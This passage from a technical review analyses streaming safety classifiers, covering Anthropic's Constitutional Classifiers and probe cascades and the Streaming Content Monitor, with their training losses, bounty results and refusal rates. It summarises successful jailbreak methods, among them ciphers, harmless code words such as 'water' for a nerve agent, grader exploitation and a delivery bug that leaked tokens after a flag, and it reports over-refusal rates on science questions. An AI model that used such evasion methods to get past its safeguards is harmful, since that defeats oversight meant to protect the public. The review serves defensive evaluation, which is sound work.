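(Their printed formula leaves out the current token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, include it when they restate the rule, and the example below does the same.)

Suppose the classifier gives a five-token response the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5.

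| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
| Loss if safe, direct | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| Loss if safe, maximum | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 3.9 |
| Loss if harmful, direct | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 7.8 |
| Loss if harmful, maximum | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 5.0 |

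In use, the system would stop this response at token 3. If the response is safe, the halt is a mistake, and the low scores at tokens 4 and 5 come too late to undo it. The direct loss is still small at those two tokens. The cumulative maximum penalizes the mistake at every remaining position, which almost doubles the total loss. If the response is harmful, the halt is correct and the later scores make no difference to the user. The direct loss still adds 3.5 for tokens 4 and 5, while the cumulative maximum adds only 0.7.

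The maximum also discourages the classifier from halting on an innocent opening. Suppose two 600-token training responses share their first 100 tokens, after which one turns harmful and the other stays safe. With the direct choice, the loss on the shared part is smallest at a score of 0.5, as Cunningham and colleagues note for a similar pair, even though the shared text is harmless. With the maximum, a score of s on the opening raises the loss on the safe response at all 600 positions but lowers the loss on the harmful one at only the first 100, because higher scores replace it once the harm appears. Minimising −100 ln s − 600 ln(1 − s) gives s = 100/700, or about 0.14. This assumes the classifier separates the two responses perfectly after token 100, which a real one won't, but the maximum still pushes the opening's score down.

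Other streaming guards use the same idea. *Kelp* (2025) argues that when the rule is to stop the stream at the first sign of harm, a guard's assessment should not return to "safe" after an unsafe prefix. *TRACE* (2026) also uses a score that never falls, but computes it differently. Its detector gives each token a hazard q_t and computes the total risk as 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_t). Twenty tokens with a hazard of 0.05 each give a total risk of 0.64, whereas the cumulative maximum of twenty scores of 0.05 is still 0.05. Combining hazards this way can detect harm spread thinly over many tokens, but a long safe response can also accumulate more risk than a short one.

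Sharma and colleagues say that the cumulative maximum can make training unstable. Training adjusts each z_t up or down, and for a safe response under the direct choice, the size of the adjustment at token t is s_t. The five tokens in the example therefore get adjustments of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the maximum, token 3 gets three times 0.7, or 2.1, and tokens 4 and 5 get none. In a long response, one token can receive most of the adjustment. Early in training, when the scores are close to arbitrary, the highest score may well fall on a meaningless word and then move elsewhere after the next update.

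Their solution is to begin with the direct score and shift gradually to the maximum:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t).

The weight ω rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, then stays at 1. At token 5 in the example, p_t is 0.1 at the start, 0.4 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 once ω reaches 1. By then the classifier has usually learned roughly which tokens matter, so it is safer to rely on the maximum. Sharma and colleagues report that using the maximum improved performance and that the gradual shift kept training stable, but they give no figures for either. Cunningham and colleagues later found that another loss worked better for the small probes in Anthropic's 2026 system.

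### What the paid attackers managed

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. Both classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 actively participated, meaning they made at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task over two months, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

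Participants could earn up to $15,000 by finding one method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as the unguarded model.

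Many of the better reports exploited the grading. Some participants replaced a toxin's name with a vague word such as "protein", and others asked for very long answers that earned checklist points by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores imply.

The prototype strongly resisted attacks, but it also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any operator running a general assistant. A very strict threshold makes any guard hard to get past, so the bounty results do not show how well a usable version would resist attacks.

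Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (a model trained only to be helpful) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. But most of the drop came from the input classifier, which works before there is any response to halt. This split depends on the order of the rows, since many prompts would presumably have triggered either classifier, and the comparison has no row for the output classifier alone. The starting rate was only 16%, probably because participants had often reworded the questions until they no longer asked for what the graders were looking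 for.

### The 128 tokens that arrived after a flag

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error in the software that delivered the response let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens is about two and a half seconds of text, or roughly 500 characters. That is enough for a temperature, a quantity and the name of a solvent. The classifier's score at the moment of the flag would be the same whether the user received all of that text or none of it, so testing the classifier alone could not have revealed the problem. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the whole path from model to user.

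Microsoft's asynchronous filter allows by design about twice what Anthropic treated as a serious defect, although Microsoft counts from the violation and Anthropic's figure counts from the flag. How much is tolerable depends on the harm, because deleting leaked song lyrics partly repairs the damage, while deleting a synthesis step doesn't help once someone has copied it.

### A version that people could use

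Sharma and colleagues then built and separately tested a second system that refused less often. They fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and used them to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The constitution covered only chemical weapons and had a much longer list of harmless topics. They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful refusals under fixed limits on three sets of ordinary or borderline prompts. This method counts false alarms per conversation instead of per token, which is necessary because every additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

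Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4%. A program generated these prompts by combining known attacks and disguises, so the result cannot be compared with the 0.5% from the bounty, which used different prompts and rules and a stricter system.

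In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues report that a later build of the same two-classifier design refused 0.073% of live traffic in its first week, so the early estimate may have been too high for later versions.

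The classifiers block chemistry conversations more often than the average over all traffic suggests. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes when Sharma and colleagues held the share of attacks caught constant, which suggests that the classifiers were not capable enough to tell advanced chemistry from weapons work.

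The output classifier did better on attacks with unfamiliar disguises than on those with familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The disguises were new to the input classifier, but the responses they produced were not necessarily unusual. Elaborate jailbreaks also tend to make the model write worse answers, which may look more suspicious. An attacker can word the prompt however they like but still needs a response that makes sense, which is a good reason to check responses.

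However, the answer only has to make sense to someone who has the prompt. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a similar system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Successful methods included ciphers and harmless code words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman. An output classifier that cannot see the prompt may be unable to detect what "water" means. Anthropic points out that it made attacks easier by giving participants an automatic grader that showed when they were getting close, and by leaving the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes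 the 2026 replacement, which evaluates the prompt and response together.

### The 23.7% is computation, not waiting time

The second system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from token counts and Anthropic's prices, and did not measure how long users waited. For simplicity, they also assumed that the output classifier reads each finished response once, so the figure is not based on scoring responses as they are generated.

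In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens long, including any earlier conversation and documents, while the average response was 607. The output classifier therefore reads about 3% of the tokens. Since both classifiers start from the same model, that share corresponds to around 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points of overhead. Streaming probably added more than this, because processing tokens one at a time generally uses hardware less efficiently than reading a finished text all at once. Even if it added several times as much, the input classifier would still account for most of the overhead.

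Sharma and colleagues list a short time to first token among their requirements but do not report a measurement of it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, say that a separate output classifier delays the text by at least one forward pass, the time the classifier takes to process one token, but they do not give a duration either.

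### Did the halts come early enough?

Most of the automated tests graded complete responses, so a halt near the end of a dangerous answer could count as a success. Sharma and colleagues checked for this using the second system's results on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which it had blocked 96.70%. For each attempt that only the output classifier had blocked, they cut the response at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, leaving only what a user would have received. A language model then compared these shortened responses with an unguarded model's answers and judged 117 of them harmful. Late halts therefore exposed users to harmful answers in 1.17% of all attempts, on top of the 3.30% that the system failed to block.

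The 1.17% is reassuring about the two classifiers together, but it is weaker evidence about the output classifier alone, because Sharma and colleagues do not report how many of the 9,670 blocks each classifier made. If the input classifier made 9,000, the output classifier made 670, and about 17% of those were late. If the input classifier made 5,000, about 2.4% of the output classifier's halts were late. The grader also checked for a harmful answer to the original question, so a response cut off after one dangerous detail could pass as harmless. Counting the tokens between the start of the harmful content and the halt would have shown how much got out.

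An appendix comes closest to a comparison with a finished-output guard. Sharma and colleagues trained each classifier in two forms. One uses a value head, and the other reads the text inside a written description of the task and predicts the verdict as the next word. The second form was more accurate for both inputs and outputs, although the gap was smaller for outputs. It stays closer to what a language model learns in its original training, and the description specifies what to look for. Anthropic still chose the value head for the output classifier because it was simpler to stream.

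Convenient streaming thus came with some loss of accuracy, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of halting. An operator could also run the more accurate form on partial text, using more compute. A direct test would use one output classifier on the same responses in two ways. In the first, it would halt each response at the first score over the threshold. In the second, the system would hold each response back until the end and judge it once, with the threshold adjusted to give the same false positive rate. The test would then compare the attacks caught, the harmful tokens delivered and the time users waited. Without it, the fall from 86% to 4.4% shows that the two classifiers together block most known attacks, but not how many a check on finished responses would have blocked. The 0.38-point rise in refusals also covers both classifiers, so it does not show how often a single high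 score cut off a safe answer partway through.

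## Anthropic's 2026 system, which adds probes and a second check

The output classifier in Anthropic's first system could miss harm that is recognizable only when the output is read with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., Anthropic, January 2026) reports that attackers had learned to exploit this weakness and describes the system Anthropic built to fix it.

The attacks made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of GPQA science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were concerned about the spread between those two figures because a future attack might reduce accuracy even less.

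### Reading the response beside the prompt

An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the response. It scores the prompt before the model writes anything, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them, taking the prompt into account each time. The classifier stores its intermediate results from the prompt so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. This saves a lot of computation because prompts are usually much longer than responses.

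Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's usual input classifier also worked well on exchanges, so they used it for both jobs and dropped the separate output classifier. The new system used about 50% more compute than the two-classifier system because the old output classifier was a smaller model. If reading the prompt took the same compute in both systems, reading the response must account for at least a third of the exchange classifier's compute, although responses made up only about 3% of the tokens in the earlier sample. Checking text as it is written therefore seems to take much more compute per token than reading the prompt.

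Anthropic again paid people to attack the systems, this time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, by the same grading standard as in the first bounty. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries against the researchers' version of the two-classifier system, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

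The exchange classifier achieved this without being stricter. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused about half as many requests as the older system.

### A probe that costs almost nothing

The next step was to make the checking cheaper. While a language model writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, and the model normally discards them once they have served their purpose. A linear probe reuses them. The probe in this system joins the lists from all the layers into one long list, ψ_t, and computes

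z_t = W · ψ_t + b.

This is the same weighted sum that the value head in the 2025 output classifier computed. A sigmoid function again converts the result, called a logit, into a score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, +4 gives 0.98 and −4 gives 0.02.

The value head, however, sat on a separate language model that had to process every token itself. The probe is a native guard, which reads the hidden states of the model writing the response, while an external guard is a separate model that reads the text. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, or about 1/21,000 of the roughly 8 billion that an external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs. But the probe's weights fit only one model's hidden states, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model it guards.

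Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. It outperformed a small external classifier and nearly matched one about three times as large, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it halt responses on its own.

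The 1.4% figure is of little use for judging how early the system stops attacks, because a flag on the last token still counted as stopping one, as in most of the 2025 tests. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that counting this way may understate the attack success rate.

### Averaging away single spikes

To keep a single spike from halting a safe response, Cunningham and colleagues replaced each logit during training with the mean of the latest 16:

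z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

Suppose the system halts when the logit rises above 0, and every word in a harmless response gets −4 except for one odd word that gets +6. If the system judged that word alone, its score would be 0.998 and the system would halt the response. The average of one +6 and fifteen values of −4 is −54/16, or about −3.4, which is a score of 0.03, so the response continues.

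The same averaging delays a correct halt. If the response turns harmful and every logit from then on is +4, the average after k harmful tokens is (8k − 64)/16, which first turns positive at the ninth token. At 50 tokens a second, that is a delay of less than a fifth of a second, though the user may receive those nine tokens. A longer window would suppress longer bursts of false alarms but delay correct halts further. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

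When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window:

m_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · m_(t−1).

The system only has to store the previous average for each response, instead of the last 16 logits. The influence of old tokens fades gradually instead of ending when they leave the window. With α = 2/17, a common match for a 16-token window, the single +6 would raise the average from −4 to about −2.8, and the lasting switch to +4 would turn it positive after six tokens. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the moving average, because the sliding window already worked well.

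### Why a harmless opening gets a score of 0.5

The probe's training examples, like those of 2025, have one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a safe one share a harmless opening, and the probe gives a token in it the score p, ordinary cross-entropy gives a total loss of

−ln p − ln(1 − p).

Its slope is −1/p + 1/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.5. At that score, the two losses add up to 1.39. A score of 0.1 would describe the text better, but it raises the total to 2.41. With more than two exchanges, the total loss is lowest when the score equals the share of exchanges with that opening that end up harmful. Training sets for safety classifiers usually contain far more harmful exchanges than real traffic does, which pushes scores on innocent openings too high.

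Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe thinks the text is at that point. The weight is

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / (the sum of exp(z̄_s / τ) over all the scored tokens s).

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. If τ is very large, every token counts equally, and if it is close to 0, only the highest-scoring tokens count. Anthropic set it to 1.

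The table compares this with equal weighting for two responses of 200 tokens. The averaged logit jumps straight from one level to the other in these examples, a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short.

| Response | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: −4 for the first 100 tokens, +4 for the rest | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Safe: −4 throughout, except for ten tokens at +4 | 0.22 | 3.99 |

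In the harmful response, the probe correctly gave the harmless opening a low score. Equal weighting still penalises that score heavily, while softmax weighting gives the opening's 100 tokens only about 0.03% of the total weight. In the safe response, the ten tokens the probe scored wrongly would have been enough to halt the response, however well it scored the rest. Softmax weighting puts over 99% of the weight on those ten tokens.

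The cumulative maximum in the 2025 classifier had a similar purpose, but it could concentrate most of the training adjustment on a single token. Softmax weighting shares the adjustment among all the tokens with high scores. In tests on the probe, softmax weighting worked better than both the cumulative maximum and a version that gradually shifts to the cumulative maximum. Softmax weighting and smoothing each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

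### A second classifier for 5.5% of traffic

A cascade uses a classifier that needs little compute to check everything, and one that needs more to check only what the first flags as suspicious. In Anthropic's first version, both were external exchange classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that reduction came from a newer second classifier and better engineering, which alone cut compute threefold. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

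Since the first classifier accounted for most of the remaining cost, replacing it with a probe removed most of that too. In the final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange during generation. If its score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

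Suppose again that the system blocks an exchange when the logit is above 0. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the response continues. If the classifier instead gives +1, the combined logit is 1.55, and the system halts the response.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. Out of 10,000 requests, about 550 would get a second check and five would be refused. A probe that halted all 550 would be unusable. As a first stage, it can be wrong most of the time, because a false alarm uses some extra computation instead of blocking someone's answer. A missed attack is more serious, because the second classifier never checks an exchange that the probe lets through.

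Keeping the probe's score in the final decision also helps. On the attack data, the probe's and the external classifier's rankings of exchanges were less alike than those of two external classifiers, so the probe and the classifier could each correct some of the other's mistakes. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks than combining two external classifiers, which cost more. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to measure the result, which usually makes a method look better than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on that choice.

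Anthropic does not report how long the second check takes or whether the user keeps receiving text while it runs, so the check's effect on users' exposure to harmful text is unknown.

The monitors OpenAI described in 2025 for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also have two tiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first tier is a fast classifier that decides whether content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and only such content goes to a second classifier that requires more computation. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get around the safeguards, so it should send ordinary biology homework to the second stage less often. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's second tier halts a response midway, holds it back until the check is complete, or reviews it afterwards. Two tiers reduce the computation needed for checking in all three cases, but only halting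 a response or holding it back can keep harmful text from the user.

### One vulnerability is too few for a ranking

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems and report compute use on a scale where their version of the 2025 design is 100. The final column below adds 95% intervals calculated from their counts.

| System | Relative compute | Production requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attack queries (95% interval) |
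|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Probe, then second classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

The drop in added compute is by far the clearest result. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

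The final system also has the lowest vulnerability rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. That ranking is based on a single discovery in 198,000 queries. If attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number of μ, the chance of finding one or none is e^(−μ) × (1 + μ), which is 2.5% when μ is 5.57. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−μ), which is 2.5% when μ is 0.025. One discovery is therefore compatible with an expected number between 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing by the number of queries gives 0.1 to 28.1 per million, a range that includes the observed rates of all three other systems.

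If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the 2025 design, attackers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none. If it were only as good as the cascade of external classifiers, they would find one or none about 48% of the time, so the experiment can hardly distinguish the final system from the cascade.

The evidence is better for reading the prompt and response together. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in total across 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all four systems had the same underlying rate, a split this favourable to those three would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That figure assumes that discoveries are independent, which they are not, since one skilled attacker can find several.

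The systems were also tested under different conditions, which the intervals don't account for. The 2025 design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this makes little difference, because earlier work found that the classifiers mattered most. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and changed the rewards to favour attacks that worked on many questions. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the rates may understate how good those two systems are.

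The number of queries is also a crude measure of effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, or about 114 queries an hour. Scripts may well have sent many of these, and a thousand automated variations of a poor idea lower the vulnerability rate without testing the system much. Anthropic's bounty alone would have missed the universal jailbreaks that experts outside the programme found for the cascade of external classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools.

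The final system's refusal rate was slightly worse than that of the two before it, at five per 10,000 requests (0.05%) instead of about four. Anthropic's shorter account reports an 87% drop, but it compares the 0.05% with the uncertain 0.38-point estimate from 2025. The 2025 design refused 0.073% of requests in live use, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the results. It includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would have refused wrongly.

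### What arrives after a halt

Anthropic has since built on this design. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and the language model together determine whether to block the conversation. This first stage is closer to OpenAI's topic filter than the first stage in the January paper was.

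When a request triggers a classifier, the developer gets a reply with the status code for success, HTTP 200, according to Anthropic's documentation, so software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. Besides the stop reason, the reply can name the policy area that triggered it: cybersecurity, biology, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, or other harms. Developers who enable a substitute model can accept the one Anthropic recommends for that policy area or list up to three of their own. If the substitute is overloaded, they get the original refusal.

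Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Anthropic's own apps automatically rerun a blocked request on a less capable model, show a notice and label the answer with that model's name. Biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to another model themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, with no second answer from another model.

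The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a switch.

A false alarm is less disruptive when the user still gets a substitute answer, so Anthropic can use stricter thresholds than it could if every flag left the user with no answer. But a false alarm can affect more than one answer. In the apps, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back, and if the original request is still there, the same safeguards may well trigger again. For developers who have enabled the substitute, Anthropic's servers send later requests in that conversation directly to the substitute model for about an hour.

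### False alarms on newer models

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure is not comparable to the 0.05% in the January paper, because a session can contain many requests and the newer classifiers cover much more than weapons, including most of biology and offensive cybersecurity.

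Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology queries triggered about 85% fewer switches to another model. People asking about symptoms or lab results should benefit most. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so Anthropic says that professional biologists cannot yet rely on it.

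For cybersecurity, Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to raise far fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it is better at cyberattacks. *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that on FrontierBench, a capability test that Anthropic ran on Opus 5, the classifiers triggered 5% of the time, down from 42%.

Anthropic's documentation also uses "false positive" in more than one sense. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not meant to block, and treats harmless requests inside the safety margin separately. The August post also counts very low-risk requests inside that margin as false positives. Anthropic bills developers for biology requests that it refuses before any output, citing the few false positives it measures in that category. A toxicologist with a legitimate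 question may still be refused and charged without the refusal counting as a false positive under the narrower definition.

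## The Streaming Content Monitor, trained on token labels

Anthropic's classifiers learn from one label per exchange. In June 2025, Li and colleagues released the Streaming Content Monitor, a guard that learns from a label on every token, along with FineHarm, the dataset they trained it on. They built the monitor because they expected classifiers trained only on complete responses to halt harmful output late. They presented the work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that year.

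### The mismatch showed up as false alarms

To measure the problem, Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on FineHarm's complete responses, then ran them on each response as it grew. They built the classifiers from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models and used the same three models for the monitor. The table gives the macro F1 (the average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for safe ones), with the false positive rate in brackets.

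| Parameters | Classifier on complete responses | Same classifier on growing responses | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.957 (3.2%) | 0.888 (12.4%) | 0.956 (3.9%) |
| 1.5 billion | 0.982 (1.9%) | 0.878 (20.8%) | 0.979 (2.1%) |
| 7 billion | 0.928 (6.7%) | 0.786 (36.8%) | 0.975 (2.3%) |

The classifiers did much worse when they read responses as they were being generated, mainly because they flagged too many safe ones. The largest caught 98.4% of harmful responses this way, up from 92.3% when it read complete responses. Li and colleagues don't report how early these classifiers flagged harmful responses, so their experiment doesn't test the claim about lateness. SentGuard later provided better evidence for that claim when it caught far more harmful responses within two pieces once its training included partial text.

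The experiment may also overstate the mismatch. Li and colleagues tuned the classifiers by trying score thresholds up to 0.9 and requiring up to 10 high-scoring tokens for a flag. The two larger classifiers worked best at the highest values of both, so even higher values might have removed more false alarms.

The monitor avoids most of the loss, but it doesn't clearly beat a classifier that reads complete responses. It scores higher only at 7 billion parameters, where the full-response classifier did worse than its two smaller versions. The 1.5-billion-parameter full-response classifier has the best result in the table. The smallest monitor scores less than two points below the largest, which may matter to an operator short of computing power.

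### How FineHarm got its token labels

FineHarm contains 12,837 harmful and 16,245 safe responses, each with its prompt. At least four fifths come from the public WildGuard dataset, and a model without safety training wrote the rest. Li and colleagues labelled the tokens in three steps:

1. A language model splits each response into sentences and marks each sentence as harmful or harmless.
2. A filter keeps a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences is marked harmful, and a safe response only if none is.
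3. A program finds the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence and labels them harmful. Every other word counts as safe, including "the" and "with" in the middle of a dangerous instruction.

The labels therefore mark content words in harmful sentences, whether or not the words themselves are harmful. In "Find the victim's email address", the word "address" gets the same label as "victim".

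The filter probably made the dataset easier than real traffic by removing the safe answers that a streaming guard is most likely to halt by mistake. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 safe responses and ended with 16,245, a loss of 45%, and they describe no other step that would remove so many. They instructed the language model to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive", so a safe answer with one sensitive sentence, such as a careful explanation of how a poison affects the body, would fail the check and drop out of both the training and the test data.

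There is little direct evidence that the token labels are right. Li and colleagues first tried two other methods. One picked out tokens whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and one without safety training. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the response was harmless, and treated the deleted words as harmful. They inspected the results by hand and found neither method acceptable. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor on each set of labels, the macro F1 was 0.899 with the likelihood method, 0.928 with deletion and 0.979 with parts of speech. But that score measures verdicts on whole responses, which could be good even if the labels put the start of the harm in the wrong place. Li and colleagues don't report how often human readers agree with the labels.

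The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), on another streaming guard, calls FineHarm an important step because most safety datasets don't show when harm begins, but notes that its labels come from a heuristic. For Qwen3Guard, Alibaba used a more compute-intensive method, generating several continuations from each prefix to see where a response turns unsafe.

FineHarm's harmful words are spread roughly evenly from the start of responses to the end. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a guard cannot succeed by memorising positions. However, they don't report where the first harmful word falls, which determines a user's exposure. Their totals allow a rough estimate. The average harmful response has about 21 sentences, about ten of them harmful. If those ten were scattered at random, the first would come on average at sentence (21 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 2, about a tenth of the way through. Real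 responses often open with a harmless passage and then stay harmful, which would make the first harmful sentence come later.

### Training with a scorer that is later removed

The monitor is an external guard that works much like Anthropic's first output classifier, with a small layer, here called the token scorer, that turns each hidden state into a score. Unlike that classifier, the monitor also takes the prompt as input, and its score is the probability that the newest token is harmful.

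During training, a second layer called the holistic scorer reads the hidden state at the last token and scores the whole response. Both scorers use the same underlying model, so training the holistic scorer also changes the hidden states that the token scorer reads. Li and colleagues hope this helps the monitor predict how an unfinished response will continue. They discard the holistic scorer after training.

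The total loss has three parts:

L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_response + β · L_logic.

L_token and L_response are the usual cross-entropy losses for the two scorers, and α and β set the balance. L_logic links them through the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. If c is the holistic score and m is the highest token score in the response, then

L_logic = −ln(1 − c + c · m).

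Suppose the holistic scorer gives a response 0.9 and its highest token score is 0.2. The expression in brackets is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.8 instead, the loss falls to 0.20.

Li and colleagues also want every token in a safe response to count as safe, but this term doesn't enforce that. A higher m always lowers the loss, even when c is small, so the term can only raise the highest token score, and the token labels have to keep it low.

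The results with and without the term fit this reading at two of the three model sizes. Adding the term to the 7-billion-parameter monitor raised recall from 92.4% to 97.2%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.7% to 2.3%. Both rates also rose for the smallest monitor. At 1.5 billion parameters, the term raised recall and lowered the false positive rate, which the formula alone doesn't explain.

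### Halting at the fourth harmful token

The monitor counts the tokens that score at or above a threshold θ and halts generation when the count reaches k. Li and colleagues chose k = 4 for all three sizes of the monitor, and θ = 0.7 for the largest.

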